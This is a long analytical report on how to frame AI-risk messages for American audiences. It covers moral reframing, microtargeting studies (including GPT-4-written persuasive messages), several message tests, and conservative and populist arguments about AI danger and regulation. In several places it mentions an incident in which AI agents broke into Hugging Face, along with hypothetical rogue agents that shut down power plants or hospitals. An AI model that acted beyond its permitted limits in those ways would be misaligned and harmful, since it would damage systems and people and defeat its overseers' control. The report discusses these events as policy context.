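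Only about 50 conservatives took part in that comparison, so Castelo and Ward recruited 200 for the fifth experiment and strengthened the conservative version with appeals to loyalty and American tradition. Average support was 6.23 after the conservative version and 6.26 after the version based on fairness and care. With 188 people left after exclusions, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.3 standard deviations, which rules out a large advantage for the conservative version but not a modest one. Castelo and Ward suggest that the message might have worked better from a trusted conservative source.

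Safety campaigners can draw only limited lessons from these results. An argument that AI is useful has to overcome conservatives' sense of risk, whereas a warning about AI is consistent with it. Republicans were also more concerned about AI than Democrats when Castelo and Ward published their paper, but by 2026 Democrats were more concerned.

None of these experiments tested a warning about catastrophic AI risk, so they don't show how much a loyalty or purity frame would change people's minds about losing control of AI. The climate research is the closest substitute, but AI differs from climate change in ways that could make reframing more or less effective. Fewer people have a settled view of AI, which might leave more room for a message to work, as it may have done in the early climate experiments. But conservatives have had less reason to see AI safety as a liberal cause, so there may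 be less resistance for reframing to remove.

### What a campaign can expect

A campaign that writes a good message in an audience's own moral language should expect a gain of a few percentage points at most. A good message without the moral matching would probably produce most of that gain, and the campaign can lose any extra gain from matching if it misjudges the audience's values.

A letter that appeals to loyalty can do worse among conservatives than a general letter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 conservatives rank loyalty first and the rest rank something else first, usually care. The loyalty letter moves the 20 by 3 points more than the general letter does, but moves the other 80 by 1 point less. Its average effect relative to the general letter is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1, or −0.2 points. With these effects, the loyalty letter is better only if more than a quarter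 of its readers rank loyalty first. To find out which letter is better, the campaign would have to ask readers what they rank first or test both letters on a sample.

For a public AI campaign with little money for testing, messages about care are the safest place to start. Most liberals and most conservatives rank care as their top value, and protecting people from harm is the most direct reason to worry about a catastrophe. Loyalty and purity messages are also worth testing, but on people of all political views, because the megastudy suggests that a frame designed for conservatives may work about as well on liberals.

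Reframing may help more with AI policies that an audience resists. Most Republicans already put safety ahead of innovation, so a patriotic argument for safety in general has little opposition to overcome. A patriotic argument for an international treaty would be a harder and more useful test of reframing, though it might still fail because of solution aversion.

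## Whether tailored messages beat one message for everyone

Besides moral values, campaigns match messages to people by party, age, personality or anything else they know about them. Tailoring is worthwhile only if it works better than sending everyone the same good message. The gain from tailoring is the average effect when each group gets the message that works best on it, minus the average effect of the best single message for everyone.

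### Working out the gain

In symbols:

Gain = Σᵢ wᵢ × maxₘ(eₘᵢ) − maxₘ(Σᵢ wᵢ × eₘᵢ)

Here eₘᵢ is the treatment effect of message m on group i, wᵢ is that group's share of the audience, and maxₘ is the highest value across messages.

Suppose an audience has two groups of equal size and a campaign has two messages. The table shows how many percentage points each message adds to support for a testing law.

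| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Whole audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Message B | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Each group's best message | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

Suppose an audience has two groups of equal size. Message A moves group 1 by 4 points and group 2 by 2, while message B moves group 1 by 1 point and group 2 by 5. Either message alone moves the audience by an average of 3 points. Sending A to group 1 and B to group 2 moves it by 4.5, a gain of 1.5 points. Tailoring helps only when the best message differs between groups. If B moved group 2 by only 1 point, A would be the best message for both groups and the gain would be zero, even though A works twice as well on group 1 as on group 2. Tailoring also helps less when one group is much larger than the other. If group 1 made up 90% of the audience, A alone would average 3.8 points and tailoring 4.1.

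A campaign can only estimate how much each message moves each group, and picking the message with the highest estimate for each group exaggerates the gain from tailoring. Suppose ten messages all move four equal groups by exactly 3 points, so tailoring gains nothing. If each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the ten in any one group will be about 6.1 points on average. Averaging each message over all four groups cancels some of the error, so the best single message will appear to move people by about 4.5 points. The campaign would then report a gain of about 1.5 points from tailoring when the true gain is zero. To avoid this, researchers can choose the messages using one sample and measure their effects on another.

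### Choosing among finished ads

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested the use of data about individuals to decide which message each of them sees. They used video ads for two causes, an immigration bill called the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 and universal basic income. According to MIT News, more than 23,000 people in the first phase either watched one ad or, in the control group, received only basic information about the policy. The researchers used the results to train a computer model to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person. In the second phase, more than 5,000 people saw the ad the model predicted would work best on them, the ad that had done best overall, a random ad or only the basic information.

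Choosing ads by a single trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best overall ad. If the best overall ad raised support by 3 points, the targeted ads would raise it by about 5. Using more traits, up to four, added nothing. This may be partly because dividing people by four traits leaves few people in each group, which makes it harder to tell which ad works for them. The gain also differed substantially between the two causes advertised, and was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common type of campaign. MIT News discloses that Google and Meta, which both sell targeted advertising, have funded other work by two of the researchers.

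Other evidence suggests that different groups respond to the same ad in much the same way. During the 2016 presidential race, researchers tested 49 campaign ads on 34,000 people and found small effects that varied little with the viewers' party. Both findings can be true, because most ads can work about equally well on both parties while a few work much better on one. A campaign can gain by finding those few. They are likely to exist for an immigration bill, because the parties had been fighting about immigration for years. The parties haven't fought about testing AI systems for nearly as long, so a campaign for a testing law would probably gain less from tailoring.

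Finding a better ad for everyone may be a larger opportunity than tailoring. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that young, progressive and very political campaign staff mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters. They probably choose ads that are much less persuasive than they could be. Campaigns with money can correct for this by testing ads. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, studied 146 experiments from 2018 and 2020, in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people, or roughly 800 per ad.

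### Messages written by language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, remove most of the work of writing a separate message for each person. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 up to nine facts about a participant, such as age and party, and had it write a message of about 200 words for that person. Other participants read a general GPT-4 message written without such facts, or one based on wrong facts about them. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to support, relative to a control group.

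| Issue | Tailored to the reader | General message | Tailored using wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the general message did slightly better than the tailored one, though chance could explain the difference. On China and NATO, the general message was clearly better. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader made no measurable difference, and tailoring worked no better on one party than on the other. Messages based on wrong facts about the reader did about half as well as the general ones, so tailoring is risky for campaigns with unreliable voter data.

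Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes, for example by treating every Democrat as holding the most common Democratic view. That could also explain why Tappin and colleagues got a better result. They chose ads based on how similar people had responded, while GPT-4 had to infer what would work from a description. Hackenburg and Margetts also point out that their participants leaned liberal and Democratic, so the study provides less evidence about conservatives. They add that a stronger model might do better.

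Evidence from later models is similar so far. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three studies that randomly varied whether a model used a participant's personal data. The researchers measured each person's attitude on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the message or conversation, which makes small effects easier to detect. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.9, this design needs only about a fifth as many participants as asking once. Even with this design, personalization had a comparatively small effect, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research. The survey also describes an experiment in which personalized chatbots encouraged people to help the environment. Tests on simulated users predicted a large change in behavior, but real people showed no significant change. A campaign that tests its drafts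 on simulated voters could likewise overestimate their effect.

The results more favorable to tailoring mostly concern personality. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports four studies in which ads were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality. It estimates that moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 people. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage remained even when popups warned readers that an ad might be targeted.

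However, the estimate of 2,490 counts people as persuaded if they rate an ad above the midpoint of a five-point persuasiveness scale. Like the slider ratings in Diffusion's Californian survey, such scores don't show that anyone's opinion changed. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), a review, found that people rate messages matched to their personality as more persuasive, but that none of the three studies that measured attitudes directly found a significant advantage for targeted messages. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) similarly reports that, in conversations about charity, changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on how much they gave.

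### Seismic's ranking test

Nobody appears to have measured how much tailoring improves warnings about AI. Three organizations have tested AI messages on Americans, using different methods to answer different questions.

The Seismic Foundation's test covers the widest range of topics. On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 American adults. They used maximum difference scaling, asking each person 15 questions that each showed four of the messages at random. The person picked the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to. A message's score rises when people pick it as most likely and falls when they pick it as least likely. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the ranking is fairly precise.

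Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction scored lowest. The three messages about children got similar scores, while those about mental health varied widely, mainly because respondents disliked one of them. Extinction ranked last or second-to-last among most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

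Trump voters could like the weapons messages more than other people do and still prefer the ones about jobs, so the ranking doesn't establish that campaigners should talk to conservatives about weapons and to everyone else about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concrete topics such as jobs and children beat abstract ones in every demographic group, which suggests that the best theme doesn't differ much from group to group. If so, campaigners have little to gain from tailoring by theme.

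The ranking also had no control group, so it doesn't show whether any message changed anyone's mind. People had to pick a best message even if none of the four would move them to act. An extinction message could come last and still change more minds than the others if it told people something new. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports an experiment better suited to measuring changes in opinion. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles, which for one group emphasized severe, large-scale risks.

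A message about jobs, the winning theme, could worry people without making them want a testing law. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction messages fail. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers they have never experienced. The researchers concede that nobody has tested these explanations on AI messages. Their test took place nine months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which may have weakened the third explanation.

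Seismic wrote the paper with the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The paper lists no outside funder.

### The Engagious dial tests

Engagious, a focus group company, tested scripts about AI risk in two rounds, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, 2026. The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to show their reactions from moment to moment.

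The script in the July round argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard about. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and recommends the same sequence for men and women on both sides:

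1. Begin with current problems, such as lost jobs, data centers and harm to children.
2. Describe the Hugging Face break-in as an emerging problem.
3. Move on to future dangers, including people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI that threatens humans by itself.
4. Ask for specific rules, such as government testing, incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

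The August round suggests that a better example made tailoring unnecessary. After the July round, a campaign might reasonably have quoted executives to liberals and looked for something else for conservatives. The differences that remained in August were in people's objections. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation," while some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. A speaker could use the same script with both audiences and prepare different answers to their questions.

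The evidence for this is thin. The memo doesn't give the number of participants. If ten people of each of the four kinds heard each script, 20 conservatives would have heard the version with the executives and 20 the version with the break-in. Support in the two groups would have to differ by about 30 percentage points to stand out from chance. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, acknowledging that the danger sounds like Hollywood and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is "dehumanizing," which scored much better. The break-in may still account for most of the improvement, but the tests can't confirm it.

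Engagious also tested a script that argued against safety rules, and participants doubted many of its claims about health, food and the economy. This is weak evidence that such arguments fail, because a company with money at stake would probably write a better script.

In the July round, participants supported all six rules that Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. If larger samples confirm this, a campaign could win agreement with those rules without mentioning catastrophe, though it might still need the warning to make people care enough to press their representatives. The memo doesn't name the client who paid for the tests.

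### The FrameWorks experiments

Of the three, only the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to talk about social issues, ran randomized experiments. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on three online experiments with 7,867 American adults. Participants either read a short message for at least 30 seconds or saw no message, then answered questions about AI.

The institute measured small effects from messages about bias in AI. Agreement that biased AI causes harm was 6.5% higher than in the control group among people who saw a message saying that AI "echoes" the interests of powerful people. It was 1.75% higher among those who saw a version that mentioned bias but not power, a difference that could be due to chance. Agreement that AI is unbiased fell by about 4% when a message compared AI to an amplifier.

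The FrameWorks Institute tested 32 messages on at least five sets of questions. Even if none of the messages worked, about eight of those 160 comparisons would look significant by chance. The institute also used interviews and focus groups to decide what to recommend, which offers some protection against such false positives.

About 40% of the participants were Republicans and nearly half were Democrats, but the FrameWorks Institute doesn't report results by party. A breakdown would not have helped much, because each message had only about 225 readers, of whom about 90 would be Republicans. The experiments therefore can't show whether different messages worked best for Republicans and Democrats. The institute recommends one set of frames for everyone, and its toolkit for advocates, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), is meant to help a whole coalition speak in the same terms.

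One of those frames could work against campaigners who warn of catastrophic risk. The FrameWorks Institute advises advocates to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and is not aware or conscious as humans are. In interviews and focus groups, this definition reassured people who had said that AI might one day take over. The institute counts that as a success because it wants people to think about discrimination and how humans control AI. A group that warns about losing control of AI would count it as a failure. If both groups belong to the same coalition and share a script, opening with this definition could undo the later warning.

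The definition may also be less reassuring now. The institute ran its experiments between July 2022 and March 2023 and held its last interviews in August 2024. Nobody has reported whether it would reassure someone who had just heard about the Hugging Face break-in.

The MacArthur Foundation's Technology in the Public Interest program was a partner in the first phase of this research, which produced the FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (2021). The institute mentions partners in the later phase but doesn't name them.

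## Conservative and populist-right arguments about AI danger

American conservatives disagree about AI. Accelerationists want companies to build it quickly under few rules. Populists distrust large companies and claim to speak for ordinary workers and families. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* calls the accelerationists the "Tech Right" and the populists the "MAGA base." It places the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, whom Trump made his AI and crypto czar, in the Tech Right, and the podcaster Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, in the MAGA base.

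Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, makes many of the populist arguments in Congress, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, supplies polls that support them. The arguments start from different premises. Some support rules on dangerous AI systems, while others support rules that would not address catastrophic risk.

### Children and family

The argument about children assumes that a child cannot judge a product designed to act like a friend. It holds that parents should decide what reaches their children, but that they can't supervise every conversation with a chatbot, so the law has to restrain the company. In a September 2025 speech to the National Conservatism Conference, an annual gathering of the nationalist right, Senator Hawley said that protecting children "should be our lodestar." As his two main examples, quoted in *ICYMI* (Senator Hawley's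 office, 2025), he said that Meta's internal documents had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and that ChatGPT had encouraged a troubled teenager to kill himself.

Hawley wanted technical standards to stop chatbots from harming minors, and suggested age checks like those for driving and drinking. Keith (2026), in *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*, reports that on October 21, 2026, he and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Google with nine questions about its AI in schools, including whether children were becoming dependent on it.

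This argument has wide appeal. In December 2025 the Institute for Family Studies surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with extra respondents in Michigan and five Republican states. Michael Toscano and Lyman Stone (2026) report in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children. But the argument covers only present harms. An age check on a chatbot would not stop an AI agent from breaking into a hospital's computers, and a parent could get every rule Hawley proposed for children without having thought about catastrophe.

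### Distrust of Silicon Valley

Populists also argue that a few technology companies already have too much power and that AI will give them far more. In June 2026 Senator Hawley spoke at a gala held by American Compass, a populist think tank with close ties to Vice President Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. He said that AI, left to itself, would "gather power into the fewest hands the world has ever seen." He told Republicans to choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and "the party of the covenant," by which he meant the party of workers, families and small towns (Senator Hawley's office, 2026, *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*).

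This argument does concern catastrophic risk, because extreme concentration of power is a form of catastrophe. A company could cause it with an AI system that does exactly what its owners want. Someone persuaded by Hawley's speech may therefore want to break up or restrain AI companies but see little need to test whether AI systems obey their owners.

Bannon connects distrust of AI companies to loss of control. On September 15, 2026, he spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington event organized by the Future of Life Institute. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that he promised Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs." In a statement quoted in The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Turns on Trump to Team Up With Bernie*, he said those oligarchs had "put the nation and mankind in jeopardy."

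Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from executives whom populists distrust, and Engagious found that such warnings had little effect on conservatives. Bannon's statement also addresses this problem for campaigners by treating the warnings as a confession. He says that the oligarchs are "finally being forced to admit" they lied about the danger. A conservative can then accept Sam Altman's warnings without trusting him. Nobody seems to have tested this framing on an audience, though it would be easy to compare with a plain quotation from an executive.

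In NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), Bannon says he wants the president to act at once while Congress writes a longer-lasting law, and then a regulator, perhaps like the Atomic Energy Commission. He also fears that the largest AI companies want regulation because its costs would give them a "moat" against smaller competitors, and that they hope to shift financial risk onto the public.

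Critics of the industry can point to a bill that Anthropic proposed in autumn 2026. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the government could block an AI model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or causing at least $1 billion in damage. AI companies could end up paying the evaluators who judge that risk. Anthropic calls the policies sensible and says it has advocated them since June.

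Bannon's own model, the Atomic Energy Commission, has a similar weakness. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1974 largely because those two jobs conflicted. A populist who fears that companies will capture their regulator would need one with no duty to help the industry grow. Bannon's first step also depends on Trump, who rejects the warnings. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, only 11% of voters thought the president should oversee AI, compared with 28% for the technology industry, 26% for state governments and 24% for Congress.

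### Work and the worker's dignity

Hawley treats work as a source of independence and self-respect as well as income. He praises "the dignity of labor" and criticizes politicians who measure a man by his market value. On this view, neither a government check nor cheaper goods would fully make up for a lost job.

At the 2025 conference, Hawley granted that AI would write papers in seconds and draft contracts instantly, but he warned of "millions of Americans out of work." He cited one chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. UnHerd (2025) reports that he also expected machines to replace truckers and cashiers while the "tech barons" grew richer. Two months later, he and the Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. In the institute's survey, 76% supported such a requirement.

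Toscano and Stone found that 27% of voters were fairly or very worried that AI would take their job within two years, while 47% were not worried at all. People without college degrees were more worried, which supports using messages about truckers and cashiers.

The argument about work covers only present harm unless unemployment becomes so widespread that workers also lose their political influence. The reporting rule is modest too, since it would count layoffs without preventing any. It helps a safety campaign mainly by bringing worried workers into the conversation.

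### Replacing or merging with humans

Hawley's 2025 speech was mainly an attack on transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as aging and death. He argued that the American republic rests on the worth and liberty of the common man, and that transhumanists would treat ordinary people as inferior because they regard ordinary human limits as defects. According to Adams (2025), *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists' Contempt for Common People*, he concluded that the transhumanist goal "means replacing common people." In Hawley's view, AI is dangerous because it would give transhumanists the means to achieve that goal.

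Other speakers at the conference made similar arguments. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* reports that Rachel Bovard, one of the organizers, opened the event by tying conservatism to human dignity. Hawley closed by saying that people are "creatures—not gods," a religious premise that many conservatives share.

The charge that transhumanist ideas influenced the industry has some basis. Justen traces much of today's debate to the Extropians, a 1990s transhumanist mailing list whose members included Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. The founder of effective accelerationism, an online movement for faster AI progress, calls himself "post-humanist" and expects intelligence to move beyond biological bodies. But most people who build or invest in AI products have never claimed to hold such views. The pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please! mocked Hawley for treating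 the AI boom as mostly a transhumanist plot.

The history is also awkward for safety groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could kill everyone, was a prominent member of the same mailing list and at first wanted to reach superhuman AI as fast as possible. Justen adds that the typical safety advocate still likes technology. An activist who hopes that safe AI will one day cure aging would probably be a poor messenger for Hawley's argument.

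This argument extends to a very large and permanent harm, since Hawley described a future in which genetically modified people would rule over everyone else with the help of AI. However, people would choose that harm, so the argument gives little reason to fear an accident. If the objection is to replacing humans at all, a test showing that a system is reliable does not answer it, and a ban would follow more naturally than a licensing scheme. In his speech, Hawley instead proposed protections for children and workers.

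This language can also work with liberals. Engagious found that the claim "AI is dehumanizing" scored well with conservatives and slightly better with liberals.

### The states' right to legislate

Some conservatives argue that states should be free to protect their own residents, particularly when Congress has done little. In 2025 Sacks and his allies pushed for federal preemption, which would block state AI laws. Hawley, Bannon, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and the libertarian-leaning senator Rand Paul opposed it. After the Senate voted down a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, the accelerationists tried in November to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Over 290 state lawmakers signed letters opposing the move, and it also failed.

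Trump then signed an executive order in December. According to Justen, it set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" rules. Bannon complained that "tech bros" were turning the president's base away from him "while they line their pockets."

Polls favored the populists, though organizations that opposed preemption paid for several of them. *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (Institute for Family Studies, 2025) reports that 57% of voters opposed using the defense bill to preempt state AI regulations and 19% supported it. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* covers the earlier moratorium, which Republicans opposed by 50% to 31%. When the question mentioned that preemption could weaken protections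 for children, 68% of Republicans said Congress should not block state laws. The argument about children may therefore help the states' cause, but the two questions differ in other ways, and the second gave respondents a reason to agree.

The argument for state power is about who makes the rules, so it applies whether or not AI could cause a catastrophe. It would protect a state that wants strict AI testing as well as one that wants none. It could hurt a safety campaign if Congress proposed replacing weaker state laws with a strong national one. Hawley avoids this problem by supporting federal rules and objecting to blocking state laws without replacing them. Engagious tested a similar compromise, which would let states pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing, and both conservatives and liberals supported it.

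### From a faulty product to a rogue agent

Hawley's most direct argument about loss of control is that AI agents are products, and that a company that makes a product recklessly should pay for the damage. Conservatives already accept this idea for cars and medicines. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, he gave the examples of an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. "It's the people who made it who should be responsible," he said, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

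Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy soon introduced a bill to make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable when agents hack (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Under the plan Hawley had announced, developers would answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

To prove recklessness, a victim would have to show that the company took a serious risk without good reason, which is hard when even the developers can't explain why an agent acted as it did. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators at the hearing to adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. He also noted that criminal hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard that Congress wrote with human hackers in mind.

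Any form of liability is weaker against the largest disasters, because it mostly works by making companies pay afterward, and the threat of a lawsuit can't make a company account for damage greater than everything it owns. Another bill that Hawley wrote with Blumenthal would act earlier, by having the Department of Energy test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents." These could include loss of control, a foreign adversary's use of a system as a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties or the labor market. The definition covers most of the populist arguments. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September.

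Voters seem willing to hold AI companies responsible for catastrophes as well as present harms. In the institute's survey, 70% of voters supported major penalties if an AI system persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43% supported them if it gave a student wrong answers. In the six states with larger samples, five of them Republican, support was within a few points of the national figure and usually above it. The survey measured whether people want companies punished if these things happen, not how likely people think they are.

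### The accelerationists' case

Accelerationists think delay is dangerous. They expect AI to cure diseases and make people richer, so in their view every year of slower progress means more deaths and lower incomes. Andreessen has called AI's development a "moral obligation." Sacks wants the government to remove "red tape" and make the United States the easiest place to build AI infrastructure. Republican senators often add that slower progress would help China. At Hawley's hearing, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa both made that point, although Ernst also acknowledged people's fears.

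Hawley doesn't deny that AI will raise productivity, but he answers the case for growth by arguing that the gains may go to a small group while workers and families bear the losses. The disagreement is therefore partly about values and partly about how many displaced workers will find comparable jobs, a factual question neither side can settle yet. Bannon told NPR that he would cut China off from American AI technology and use the time gained to regulate at home.

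A second objection concerns censorship. Accelerationists worry that a government with power over AI would use it to control what people can read and say. Many conservatives also suspect AI companies of training liberal opinions into chatbots in the name of safety, which they call "woke AI." The argument is that officials or safety teams who decide which answers are harmful can classify conservative views as harmful. In July 2025 Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and political neutrality.

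Populists can answer the censorship objection more easily for some of their rules than for others. A law against hacking by AI agents regulates a system's actions and has little to do with its opinions. Standards for how chatbots talk to children do regulate speech, and an official would have to decide what counts as inappropriate. A campaign worried about this objection would do better to lead with hacking and weapons than with child safety, even though child safety is the more popular subject.

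Accelerationists also attack the people who issue the warnings. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win favorable rules, and others on the right describe safety groups as a front for wealthy liberal donors. The claim about donors has a factual basis. Justen reports that Coefficient Giving, which he discloses also funds his employer, has directed more than $530 million to reducing risks from advanced AI. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, a major Democratic donor.

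That is a reason to check the groups' claims carefully, but it doesn't show that the claims are false, and OpenAI itself confirmed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It also doesn't apply to all the funding, since Elon Musk was an early donor to the Future of Life Institute. The populists answer that they distrust the same companies and billionaires. Bannon's worry about a "moat" is close to Sacks's complaint about Anthropic, but Sacks concludes that there should be fewer rules, while Bannon wants rules that the companies have not written.

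In the autumn of 2026, Trump went further, calling the warnings a "SICK conspiracy" and himself "the Hoax Buster" who would expose the idea that AI will destroy the world. Bannon told NPR that he and Trump would "have to disagree" on this issue. Republicans who hear both men now get contradictory cues from their own side, and they may find it easier to agree with Bannon than with a Democrat who says the same thing.

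### What conservative audiences accept

Toscano and Stone asked people about statements by well-known figures without saying who had made them, which removed any party cue. Hawley's claim that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" won 44% agreement, compared with 35% for Sacks's call to cut red tape and 32% for Andreessen's praise of AI. Pope Leo's call for moral discernment in building AI won the most, at 60%. But these figures cover all voters, not only conservatives, and the statements differ in more than their politics, since the pope asked for something that few people would oppose.

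The survey also included a randomized experiment in which each respondent read about a Republican or Democratic candidate who favored liability for harm to children, limits on state AI laws, or faster permits for power plants that supply data centers. Respondents then said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters liked Republican candidates who supported liability. Nationally, they were fairly neutral about the other two positions, but those in the six selected states were more negative. Republican-leaning voters in Michigan and Louisiana reacted especially strongly against limits on state AI laws.

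Toscano and Stone describe these results as causal estimates, though they advise readers to treat people's statements about changing their votes with caution. Random assignment allows a fair comparison of the three positions, but it doesn't show that anyone would switch sides in a real election, where a Republican who disliked preemption might still prefer a candidate who supported it to any Democrat. The institute had also campaigned against preemption before it ran the survey. No candidate in the experiment proposed a rule aimed at preventing catastrophe.

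After hearing about both present problems and future dangers, the conservatives in Engagious's tests were "grudgingly willing" to accept government regulation, but they preferred specific rules. A campaigner addressing them should therefore describe specific measures, such as tests, incident reports or lawsuits, instead of calling for oversight in general.

Pew Research Center found that general concern about AI nonetheless fell 14 points among conservative Republicans between 2023 and June 2026, while Hawley and Bannon were warning about AI and Trump, Vance and Sacks were promoting it. The populists evidently did not prevent the drop, though concern might have fallen further without them. People can also worry less about AI and still want its makers to pay for the damage it causes.

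Some Republican politicians who have resisted regulation now talk about AI's largest risks. After the midterms Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk," according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, so they will probably sponsor the main AI bills. Support from Hawley and any colleagues he can persuade may then matter more as a signal to Republican voters than for the votes it adds.

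## National security and competition with China

At Hawley's hearing, Republican senators gave competition with China as a reason not to slow AI down. AI safety campaigners give China, and national security in general, as a reason for stricter rules. Someone who agrees that powerful AI is a security matter can therefore support or oppose stricter rules.

### From security to caution

The cautious argument treats a powerful AI system as a weapon that its makers have not secured. A terrorist group without trained biologists might get the expertise it lacks from a model that anyone can download, so the government should test models for such abilities before companies release them. A foreign state can skip years of research by stealing a finished model, which is a reason to demand better security at AI companies and to restrict the chips and models they sell abroad. An army that relies on AI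 agents needs them to follow orders, and after the Hugging Face break-in, a commander can't safely assume that they will stay within their limits. Because a rival's uncontrolled system could do as much damage as one's own, the argument concludes by calling for treaties.

Parts of this case are popular. In June 2024, TIME reported on a poll of 1,040 Americans by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path." A majority wanted tighter security at AI companies, and 63% (73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats) thought it should be illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China. But export controls also suit people who want the US to race China on AI, since they slow China down, so support for them is weak evidence of whether someone wants caution at home.

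### From security to speed

The opposing argument is also based on competition with China. In this view, if powerful AI will decide wars and dominate economies, the country that gets it first can dictate terms to the rest, and any rule that delays American companies helps China unless China adopts a similar one. President Trump has said that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world," according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). His administration's plan for AI calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance."

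Both Republicans and Democrats describe AI as a competition with China. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican senator Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race," and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China." Sam Altman asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes all three, concludes that fear of falling behind has become a powerful political argument against regulating AI.

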